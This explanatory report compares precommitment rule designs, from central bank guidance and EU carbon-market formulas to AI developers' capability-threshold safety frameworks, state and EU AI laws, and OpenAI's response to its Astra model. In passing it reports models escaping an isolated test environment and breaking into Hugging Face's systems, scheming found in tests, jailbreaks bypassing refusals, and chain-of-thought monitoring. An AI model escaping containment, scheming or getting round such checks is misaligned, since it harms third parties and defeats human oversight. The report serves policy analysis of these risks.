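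The US Federal Reserve had made a similar promise in December 2012, to keep its rate near zero at least as long as unemployment was above 6.5 per cent, forecast inflation was no higher than 2.5 per cent and long-term inflation expectations remained stable. Its policymakers considered this consistent with their earlier guidance that rates would stay low until at least mid-2015. Unemployment fell much faster than either central bank had expected.

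| | Federal Reserve | Bank of England |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | December 2012 | August 2013 |
| Unemployment threshold | 6.5% | 7% |
| Expected timing | around mid-2015 | second half of 2016 |
| First official figure below the threshold | 6.3%, for April 2014 | 6.9%, for December 2013 to February 2014 |
| New guidance | March 2014 | February 2014 |
| First rate rise | December 2015 | November 2017 |
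| Unemployment at the first rise | about 5% | about 4.3% |

Both banks changed their guidance just before the official figures passed the threshold. The Federal Reserve replaced its threshold with a promise to consider a wide range of information about jobs, inflation and financial conditions. The Bank of England said it would first use up the economy's spare capacity, which it estimated at 1 to 1.5 per cent of output, and then raise rates only gradually. In August 2016 it cut its rate to 0.25 per cent, and the increase in November 2017 only reversed that cut.

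Unemployment was a poor guide to how far the economies had recovered. In the United States the rate had fallen partly because people had stopped looking for work. In Britain employment grew quickly while productivity and wages stayed weak. Carney reasoned that a rapid fall in unemployment left the economy less room to grow and would bring an earlier rate rise. But inflation fell to about zero in early 2015, so there was little reason to raise rates. A formula tied to the 7 per cent threshold would have triggered a rise in April 2014, more than three and a half years before the Bank raised rates.

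Neither bank raised rates before its threshold, so both kept their promises as worded. But anyone who expected the first increase as soon as the threshold was reached would have been badly wrong. The episode also provides little evidence of how well this design resists pressure, because few people object when a central bank keeps borrowing cheap, and the temptation in Kydland and Prescott's model is to keep policy too loose. Low inflation suggests that the banks were right to wait, but a bank that was merely afraid to raise rates could have issued the same new guidance.

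### Permissions that run out

The carbon market's formula has its own expiry date. Under the 2018 law, the doubled intake rate would have fallen back to 12 per cent after 2023. The European Commission warned that this risked a harmful increase in the surplus and asked legislators to deal with the rate separately from the wider market reform. They extended the doubled rate to 2030, so the expiry date served its purpose of forcing a decision in time.

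The EU carbon market's exemption for most international flights to and from Europe shows how an expiry date can fail. The EU introduced it in 2013 as a temporary measure to give countries time to agree on a global aviation scheme, and legislators have repeatedly extended it. It now runs until the start of 2027, when airlines would have to hand in allowances for all departing flights. The July 2026 proposal would instead add only flights to countries within 5,000 km, starting in 2029, and review the rest in 2032.

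In both cases legislators or the Commission chose to extend the existing arrangement. Letting the intake rate expire would have loosened the policy, whereas letting the flight exemption expire would tighten it, which airlines and foreign governments have a strong reason to prevent. An expiry date helps most when supporters of an extension struggle to get a majority, and less when they are well organised and a short extension looks like the reasonable compromise. Yearly renewal of medicines has a similar weakness, as Translarna's 18 extra months showed.

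An expiry date has one advantage over a formula because it doesn't need an indicator. If nobody knows what to measure, the drafters can still choose when the permission ends and who must vote to continue it. But the date is fixed in advance, so it can arrive when a policy is working well, or years after the policy has begun to do harm.

### Reviews without an expiry date

A scheduled review has an even weaker default, because the old rule stays in force whether or not anyone does the review. Presidents Carter, Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton all told US agencies to re-examine their rules. Only Bush's 1992 order, which gave agencies 90 days, left a public record of what they did. One of his party's senior advisers later found it "difficult to pinpoint specific changes that resulted".

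McCray and colleagues found that programmes promised planned adaptation more often than they carried it out. Five of the 32 programmes met their definition, and these set standards for air quality, aircraft safety, medicines, human nutrition and animal feed. Some of the rest changed rules without seeking new evidence, while others gathered evidence but didn't change their rules. The highway safety agency repeatedly studied its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which anyone had used the studies to adjust a rule.

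The five differed a good deal in how well they worked:

- The air-quality programme had changed its standard for particles three times since 1980. Some of its reviews of other pollutants led to looser limits. Estimates cited in the survey imply that controlling particles produced about two-thirds of the measured benefits of all US regulation.
- In aviation, an accident is the trigger. The National Transportation Safety Board sends investigators to every civil air accident, and authorities had carried out more than 80 per cent of its recommendations across all forms of transport.
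- Monitoring of approved medicines was weak, because it relied on busy doctors to suspect a drug they had prescribed themselves and then file a report.
- Experts revised human nutrition standards about every five years until the programme lost its core funding in 1995. After that they did so only when enough sponsors could be found for a particular nutrient. Reviews of animal nutrition also came to depend on finding sponsors.

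All five separate the people who assess the evidence from the people who decide on the rule. Congress made the safety board independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10s and critics accused the aviation regulator and others of resisting the board's recommendations. An independent finding makes it much harder for a regulator to claim that there is nothing to act on, though it does not force the regulator to act.

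Agencies have good reasons to dislike such reviews. Companies may put off complying with a rule that could soon change, and may even prefer a bad rule to an unstable one. Re-examining old rules also takes money away from writing new ones. But McCray and colleagues point out that an expected review creates demand for research. Once everyone treats a rule as settled, hardly anyone will pay to find out whether it rests on a mistake. For particles, by contrast, Congress substantially increased the research budget, and a ten-year programme produced evidence for the coming reviews. Regular review is therefore a good way to replace a poor indicator, if someone pays for the research and the review takes place.

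### Who can change the rule

How firmly a formula binds depends on how hard it is to amend. In the EU, the Commission proposes changes to the market stability reserve, and Parliament and the governments must both agree. European Parliament's *EU Emissions Trading System and market stability reserve* (2026) describes the two as deciding "on an equal footing". The Commission treated its April 2026 proposal as urgent and did no separate impact assessment, but Parliament still took almost eight months to approve the change to a single threshold. EU leaders hope to agree on the larger July package by the end of March 2027.

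At the central banks, the committee that had set the threshold could drop it at a regular meeting without anyone else's consent, and the new guidance applied at once. The Bank of England replaced its guidance six months after announcing it, and the Federal Reserve did so after 15 months. The US air-quality programme lies between these cases. Congress wrote the duty to review the standard into law, so the Environmental Protection Agency cannot repeal it. The agency's head decides on the standard, and outsiders can go to court if the agency does not start a review.

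Notice matters as well as consent. The proposed cut in the reserve's intake rate would apply from 2028, about a year and a half after the Commission published it. That is close to the two-year delay that Kydland and Prescott suggested, and it prevents legislators from using the change to escape this year's withdrawal. The new cancellation threshold has no such delay and applies as soon as the amendment is formally adopted. (AI laws also differ in who may update their thresholds, as the next section describes.)

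A slow amendment procedure protects a formula from lobbying, but it also delays the correction of mistakes. The jump at 833 million lasted until 2023, and the error over aviation will last until at least 2028. In the earlier loss model, everything the indicator misses adds to a formula's loss, and slow amendment prolongs that loss.

### Pressure or poor measurement

The carbon market is the best evidence that a formula can withstand pressure at the moment of switching. Opponents of the formula had to win over the Commission, Parliament and a large majority of governments, and allowances were still withheld every month while they tried. But this was a fairly mild test, because withholding allowances costs thousands of companies a little each through a higher price, and no identifiable group loses what the Translarna families lost. A formula that took away a medicine or a neighbourhood's sea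 defences would face much stronger opposition.

An official who can set the reading aside does better than a formula when the indicator is poor. The central banks noticed within months that unemployment was a misleading indicator, and they stopped relying on it. But this advantage depends on officials who want the right outcome and can safely admit that they chose the wrong measure. An official under strong pressure can use the same freedom to explain away a good indicator.

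An automatic formula is also safest for steps that are easy to reverse. If governments withhold too many allowances because of a counting error, they can release them later, so the damage is limited. Cancelled allowances do not come back unless legislators issue new ones. That is probably part of why legislators have rewritten the cancellation rule twice since they introduced it, while the 833 million and 400 million thresholds have lasted since 2015. An irreversible step needs either a very good indicator or someone who can stop it.

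Drafters can also leave the finding to an official but fix its consequence in advance. The July 2026 proposal does this for carbon credits from abroad, which the EU may use to meet part of its climate target from 2036. The Commission would have to report by January 2033 on whether enough high-quality credits are available at a reasonable cost. If they are not, the yearly cut in the supply of allowances from 2036 would be 2.7 per cent instead of 1.7. No formula could measure the quality of a credit, so somebody has to judge it. But companies that want the smaller cut would know which finding to lobby for, and the Commission, which would make the finding, also proposed the credits.

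## How do AI rules tie obligations to capability?

AI developers' safety policies work much like the EU's planned rule on foreign carbon credits. A document written in advance sets out what must happen after someone makes a given finding about a model. Companies first wrote these documents voluntarily. California and the European Union now require the largest developers to have one, and by December 2026 several members of the US Congress wanted the government to make the finding too.

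### The first policies

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised governments that they would set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable without safeguards, and that in the extreme case they would not develop or deploy a model at all. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that seventeen Chinese developers made a similar pledge later that year.

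The term "if-then commitment" appeared in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, before Karnofsky took it up. He had worked on the idea with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and thought it could appeal to people who disagree about how soon dangerous models will arrive. Someone who expects them next year gets real safeguards next year, while someone who expects them never is agreeing to little more than some testing. Flood planners rely on the same feature of adaptation tipping points, since a new forecast changes the date but not the condition. (Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.)

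### An expert adviser for anyone

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could stand in for a human expert on chemical or biological weapons. Some of these weapons require only a modest budget and materials not especially hard to get. The public is fairly safe from them because few people have the expertise, and very few of those want to use it. A model that could advise as well as an expert would give every user that expertise.

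Even a novice with good advice would need materials, and Karnofsky notes that strict controls on, for example, made-to-order DNA might stop such a person. The danger of a model's ability therefore depends partly on precautions outside AI, so a threshold that is right today could become too strict or too lax even if the models don't change.

Testers cannot directly measure his trigger, a better than one-in-ten chance of success for a determined person with $50,000, six months and no deep expertise. One substitute, which needs no AI, is to give some volunteers a chat line to a real expert playing the part of a future model, and give the others no adviser. The comparison would show which steps are hardest and how much advice helps. If the expert hardly helps, the risk may be smaller than people fear. Otherwise, testers can turn the transcripts into quick questions for real models.

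Quick questions are useful only while models fail them. In a second paper, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) therefore proposed that developers also prepare a *limit eval*, the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within about a year. In the weapons example, the model would have to guide an amateur through an entire harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. If a model passed, no practical test could provide further reassurance, and the developer should act as if the model had the dangerous ability.

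A rough calculation shows why developers prefer quick tests. Suppose a developer wants to rule out, with the usual 95 per cent confidence, that novices succeed at a task one time in ten. At least 29 novices must try the task and fail, because with a true success rate of 10 per cent, all 29 would fail slightly less than 5 per cent of the time. At $50,000 each, the trial costs about $1.5 million, which a large developer can easily afford. But it lasts six months, and by then the developer may well have a better model.

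Any of these tests can also make a model look more capable than it is, if it memorised similar problems during training.

### What the safeguards must achieve

Under Karnofsky's commitment, a developer whose model has the dangerous ability must reliably prevent even determined users from getting the advice out of it. The developer must also make it very unlikely that a terrorist group could obtain the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even keep a copy.

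The second requirement is needed because the first is worthless without it. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who holds the weights can undo that training. Even when the weights were secure, users in 2024 could often bypass these refusals with particular patterns of dialogue, known as *jailbreaks*.

The commitment specifies a result but not a method, so somebody has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough. For the first requirement, Karnofsky suggests asking a team, perhaps from outside the company, to try to break the safeguards, and accepting them only if the team fails. For the second, Google DeepMind and Anthropic both drew on RAND guidelines that match each level of security to the kind of attacker it should stop.

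A developer that publishes its weights could not meet the second requirement. Karnofsky does not conclude that such a model must stay private, because open models bring large benefits, and some risks may justify tighter security at a company but not the loss of those benefits. So two people could agree that a model has crossed the threshold and still disagree about whether its developer may publish the weights.

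He also acknowledges that testers will probably never be able to prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability. For harms that build up through many small incidents, he thinks it is better to watch and respond than to commit in advance. He did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large profits. He imagined industry standards and outside audits coming next, and regulation perhaps as early as late 2026, once companies had learned which commitments were practical.

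### Choosing the thresholds

Companies had explained little about how they chose their thresholds, so Karnofsky's second paper proposed criteria for choosing them. The AI capability should plausibly arrive fairly soon and create a new risk to society. The safeguards should be difficult enough to need advance preparation, since a developer can adopt easy ones right away. The potential damage should also be very large, with either a substantial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $10 billion or a smaller but real chance of one costing more than $100 billion.

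Damage has to stay high even after people respond to the first incidents. Karnofsky's example of a risk that may fail this test is fraud. A model that was good at fraud might do harm at first, but banks would then spend more on detection, possibly using equally capable AI. He arrived at six candidates:

- advising a non-expert on making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon
- helping a moderately resourced state to deploy far more damaging weapons of this kind
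- making professional persuasion dramatically cheaper for each vote or decision changed
- dramatically improving the cyber operations of a moderately resourced state
- dramatically speeding up the discovery or use of valuable new software vulnerabilities
- automating AI research or dramatically accelerating it

The word "dramatically" is open to interpretation, a fault Karnofsky had also criticised in the companies' thresholds. This is partly why he wanted a limit eval for each threshold. Once the results are in, a company can dispute the meaning of "dramatically" more easily than it can dispute a test it chose beforehand.

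### How a company framework works

Like most company policies, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a threshold, an evaluation, an early-warning margin, a set of safeguards and a decision-maker.

The thresholds are called "critical capability levels". The 2024 version included one for a model capable of "significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biothreats". The third version, from September 2025, covers biological and other mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and the acceleration of AI research. It also covers, in a more exploratory way, models that might evade human control.

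The company tests for these levels with early-warning evaluations. It sets an alert threshold below each critical level so that it has warning before a model reaches it, much as the town set its trigger at 30 cm when the dike could handle 50. In August 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Google took precautions while it investigated whether the model had also reached the critical level.

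The safeguards were the weakest part of Google's first version. As Karnofsky pointed out in 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had specified which safeguards each threshold required, but Google left this to be decided case by case. Later versions recommend a security level for the model weights at most thresholds. For deployment, Google's staff write a *safety case*, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal governance body must find it adequate before general release.

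Under the 2024 version, if safeguards were not ready in time, Google would pause development or deployment "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise warning tests. The second option lets work continue. In February 2025 the company added that its own adherence might depend on whether other developers adopted similar protections. This is an escape clause, and Google both benefits from it and decides when it applies.

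Pistillo collects the main objections to policies of this kind: the thresholds are too loosely defined to work as triggers, the policies lack a clear procedure for regular updates, and outsiders cannot check them. OpenAI's first framework, for instance, referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, which reasonable people could read differently. The British government had recommended a better standard, under which observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed a threshold.

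Models also change faster than the documents. When OpenAI published that framework in December 2023, the company's best public model was GPT-4. Within about a year, tests of newer models had found signs of *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend, and the framework had no category for it.

Pistillo proposes watching for simpler abilities that a model would need before it could do something dangerous, and having standards bodies agree on a common list of them. Stephens and colleagues similarly used small floods to warn of large ones. A common list would let outsiders compare companies, but it could include only the routes to danger that its drafters had thought of.

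### Publishing a rule and obeying one

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the European threshold. Its main duties fall on those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. They must write, publish and follow a safety framework, and review it every year.

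The framework must explain how the company identifies abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The company may use one tier of ability or several. California doesn't set the thresholds for these tiers or specify which safeguards must follow.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning behind California's approach. AI changes so quickly that governments risk locking in a bad rule if they act early and leaving people exposed if they wait. California therefore lets the companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own practices, but requires them to disclose evidence that public bodies can check and later laws can draw on.

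This approach suits deep uncertainty, but the commitment is limited. Suppose a company's framework bars it from releasing any model that passes a certain biology test until strong safeguards are ready, and a new model passes. If the company releases the model anyway, it breaks the law, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But the company could change its framework first. It would then have 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, and the release would probably be legal.

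Two things might still restrain the company. It would have to defend the change in public, and Lohmann thought a promise gets its force from its audience. The law also prohibits materially false statements about how the company is carrying out its framework. However, the $1 million fine is only 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for even the smallest company in scope.

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. As amended, the act closely follows California's law. It gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, rather than the 15 days California normally allows, and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Illinois has a similar framework, according to Singer and colleagues.

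The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of models that pose "systemic risk" to assess and reduce serious risks, whatever their own policies say. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses systemic risk, though its developer can try to rebut this. The European Commission can also designate a model below that figure because of, for example, its test results or number of users. The Commission can fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

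A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply with the law. Signatories define risk tiers by measurable abilities, including at least one that their models have not reached, and estimate when their models will reach it. They agree to proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a developer that doesn't sign still has to satisfy the law in some other way.

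| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in scope | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with the main duties above $500 million in revenue | Much as in California | Models presumed risky above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, plus any the Commission designates |
| Do duties rise with capability? | Only through thresholds the company writes | Only through thresholds the company writes | One legal step up to "systemic risk", then tiers the company writes |
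| Who can change the scope | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department | The legislature | The Commission, unless Parliament or the governments object |
| When a framework changes | Company publishes it with a justification within 30 days | Much as in California | Signatory sends it to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with an explanation |

All three laws let companies set their own capability thresholds. They differ mainly in what a regulator can do about a poorly chosen one. In California, a company that follows a weak framework can avoid a fine as long as the framework covers the required topics. In the EU, the Commission can find that the company failed to reduce the risk. This gives European developers a stronger reason to set sensible thresholds, if the Commission has enough expert staff to challenge them.

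### Is computing power a good indicator?

All these laws decide whom they cover by counting the operations used in training. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend this practice in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). More computation generally produces more capable models, and developers and regulators can measure computation cheaply. Developers also know the approximate figure before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model, which is a considerable advantage for a rule that depends on lead time.

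Sara Hooker, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), replies that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Smaller models regularly outperform larger ones because of better data and training methods. Developers can also improve a finished model by letting it compute for longer before it answers, and a count of training operations doesn't include that extra computation.

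DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, supports Hooker's case. DeepSeek reported that the model beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on several tests, after a final training run that cost about $5.6 million. The usual estimate of training compute is six operations per active parameter per token, or fragment of training text. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, the estimate for DeepSeek-V3 is about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a third of the European threshold.

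Such progress makes any fixed compute threshold less effective over time. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today could be matched in two years with an eighth as many. A new developer could then build an equally capable model and stay well below the threshold in California's law, even though the model would be just as dangerous.

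Lowering the threshold every year would keep such models in scope, but it would also bring in many developers of models that are ordinary by then. Whether that matters depends on the risk. An ability to write persuasive advertisements may become harmless once everyone has it, while an ability to help novices make a biological weapon remains dangerous even as it gets cheaper.

The two sides are closer than they seem, because Heim and Koessler propose using computation as a first filter to pick out models for closer testing, not to determine the safeguards. An indicator that is easy to measure and available early can be rather inaccurate for that purpose, so long as someone can add the models it misses. The European law allows this, while California's depends on the legislature to act. California's revenue test creates another gap, since a well-funded start-up with no sales could train a very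 capable model and escape the main duties.

### Proposals for federal rules

In the United States, federal testing of the most advanced models was still voluntary in September 2026. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had finalised a testing framework in August but had not released it. Without the text, people outside the government cannot tell whether anyone is following the framework.

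In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He said safety advocates had earlier focused on transparency laws because the effects of advanced AI had not yet appeared and few policymakers wanted to do more. He now considered such laws insufficient.

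TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic had privately circulated a bill that would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion of damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. California uses the same figures to define a catastrophe, but there they determine what a company must write about, not when the government may intervene. A regulator would find it very hard to show in advance that a model meets the bill's test.

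In late November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and control over the pace of the whole industry. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) gives the details. A company would assess the risks whenever it started training a frontier model or began using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the model and could block its training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was "unacceptable". Outside evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees.

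"Unacceptable" is vaguer than $1 billion and gives the regulator more freedom. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. His proposal fixes in advance the consequence of an official's finding, but it lacks graduated thresholds, so a company could not work out beforehand which safeguards would satisfy the regulator.

Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposed "speed limit" on AI concerns *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system improves its own abilities without human involvement. Amodei says models cannot yet do this but may be able to soon. He suggests, as one remedy, a waiting period during which a model with "significantly greater capabilities" could not help improve future frontier models. He recommends 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself and may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic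 CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

Even if training took no time, a 14-day wait would limit a chain of models, each helping to build the next, to about 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait would limit it to four. If help from AI instead cut the time needed to build a successor from six months to three, a 14-day wait would cancel at most about 15 per cent of the time saved, while a 90-day wait could cancel nearly all of it. The actual delay would be shorter, because engineers could keep working with the previous model's help.

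An advantage of a waiting period is that nobody needs to measure exactly how dangerous a model is. If it applies to every new frontier model, as Anthropic's does, there is little room to dispute what triggers it. But when the period ends, the company can start using the model whether or not anyone has learned anything. The wait is useful only if people test the model during it and someone has the power to extend it.

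Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies these rules would bind. He has a commercial reason to want a rule that slows every developer, because it costs Anthropic less than slowing down alone. But that difference in cost is also the standard argument for making a safety rule compulsory. Amodei says a single company's defection could put the public at risk.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which circulated in November without a named author or sponsor, is the closest proposal to a full ladder of capability levels with matching obligations. The national standards institute, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would check them against real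 incidents and publish them within six months, and federal examiners working inside the companies would verify the safeguards.

The proposal is modelled on two existing systems. The Department of Energy places nuclear facilities in hazard categories largely by how much radioactive material they hold, which a safety officer can measure. Biosafety levels rely more on judgement, since staff must consider how easily a germ spreads, how severe the disease is and what the laboratory plans to do with the germ. AI hazard levels would have to resemble biosafety levels. The closest equivalent to the amount of radioactive material is the number of operations used in training, which is too weak a guide to what a model can do.

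Six months is also a short time to define capability levels that companies have struggled to define for three years. The agencies do have classified knowledge about weapons that companies lack, and their thresholds would apply to every developer, so no company could gain by raising its own. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* favours a more gradual method: governments adopt the safeguards that people already agree on and strengthen the rules "as capabilities evolve". Governments would not have to guess at future thresholds, but they would have to win a vote each time they wanted stricter rules.

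According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Congress had three serious proposals before it by early December: the draft SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations, and would give the government power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would also require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model.

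A licensing requirement keeps a model unreleased until a regulator approves it. If the regulator can instead only block releases, a model goes on sale when the regulator does nothing, and withdrawing it later means taking it from people who have come to rely on it, as the FDA had to do with the drug Makena. Licensing protects the public from an indecisive regulator, but an understaffed one would also hold up models that pose no danger.

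## What did OpenAI do when a model neared its highest cyber threshold?

In August 2026, OpenAI tested a new model, Astra, and found that it might have reached the highest level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. Federal testing was still voluntary, so OpenAI largely decided for itself how to respond. It held back part of the work on Astra, spent about four weeks strengthening its safeguards, and then released the model. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing one of its own models because of the model's cyber capabilities.

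### What the policy required

The policy was the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025. It covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two capability thresholds, High and Critical.

OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit cyberattacks, for example by running whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must then secure the model during development and protect it against misuse before releasing it. It must also guard against misbehaviour by the model itself before using it on a large scale inside the company.

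A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit *zero-days* (flaws that the software's makers do not know about) in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. According to the framework, the danger is that a single actor with such a model could hack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI itself.

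A Critical model needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI must "halt further development" of such a model until it has specified safeguards and security controls "that would meet a Critical standard". The framework has several pages of example safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones, because OpenAI expected to update the text before any model reached that level.

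OpenAI sets scores on automated tests in advance that suggest a model may have crossed a threshold, but it decides whether the model has done so by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. A board committee can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it. Amendments to the framework go through the same process, so the person who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold can also approve a change to the rule.

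The framework allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions make the exception narrower than Google's, though OpenAI would itself judge whether most of them were met.

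When this version came out, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the new framework's attention to misbehaving models inside the company but concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Its sections on safeguards mostly did not specify how confident OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked.

The legal force of the halt rule is also doubtful. California requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, but OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May to cover its legal duties there and in Europe. OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for its approach, which includes practices beyond what the law requires.

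### A breach in July

OpenAI was already slowing some research before it reached any conclusion about Astra. In July, its models escaped their isolated environment during tests of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards for these tests, but said nobody had instructed the models to attack Hugging Face.

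Astra had no part in this. One of the models was an unreleased one that OpenAI has since deactivated, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, calls this "the awkward part" of the announcement. (A later section asks whether rules written in advance can cope with such surprises.)

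OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then decided case by case which work could resume. In the first week of August, a member of its technical staff told a security conference that the company had begun "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

### From first warning to release

On the night of 6 August, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security controls, which included isolated test environments, limits on network access and stronger encryption of the model's weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, a model that carries out tasks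 by itself. Automated monitors read the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes down as it works, and alert staff to anything risky. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay the release.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) disclosed further pauses. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This stage of training rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many other workloads involving Astra. Some training and testing of Astra continued because that work met the new requirements.

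OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. It had previously concentrated on the runs it thought riskiest. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alarms is false, they should pause the work.

On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra. Four days later, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the current version met the Critical threshold.

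Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra succeeded far more often than Sol, and it also found and used two unreported flaws during the test. In expert-led assessments, it found new flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. The definition of Critical requires exploits in "many" systems, more than these published examples cover. OpenAI may have had further evidence, or it may have been unsure and chosen to be cautious.

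In the same announcement, OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough for release, and the model went on sale on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that OpenAI at first limited cyber work to defensive tasks, such as reviewing code for flaws. OpenAI blocked the creation of exploits but planned to give trusted users more of the model's abilities later.

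The new monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the model on the monitored tasks. This is less than 20 per cent of OpenAI's total computing, because the company also uses chips for other work. An OpenAI spokesperson said customers would not pay for the monitoring directly, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. It is unclear how long the whole episode delayed Astra, because OpenAI had not announced a release date.

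### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

| What the framework called for | What OpenAI did | Did it comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Start on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold | Announced new controls the day after it concluded that it could not rule out Critical | Yes |
| Halt development until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard | Paused only the Astra work that fell short of its new controls | Depends on the reading |
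| Protect a Critical model during development | Isolated the work, encrypted the weights and monitored all use of tools | Yes, by its own assessment |
| Update the framework before any model reaches Critical (an expectation, not a promise) | Announced a rewrite on 18 August but classified Astra under the old text | No |
| Sufficiently reduce the risk before release | Judged its safeguards sufficient on 1 September | Yes, by its own assessment |
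| Publish test results and reasons | Published several posts and a long safety report | Yes |

The rule in the second row matters most. Read strictly, it required OpenAI to stop developing Astra until it had written a Critical standard. OpenAI could reply that no halt was due in August, because it had found only that Astra might be Critical. Another passage of the framework covers models that developers only forecast to reach that level, and it requires extra safeguards during development but does not mention a halt. By the time OpenAI made the formal finding, its new controls were in place, so it could treat the condition for resuming work as already met and continue without a pause.

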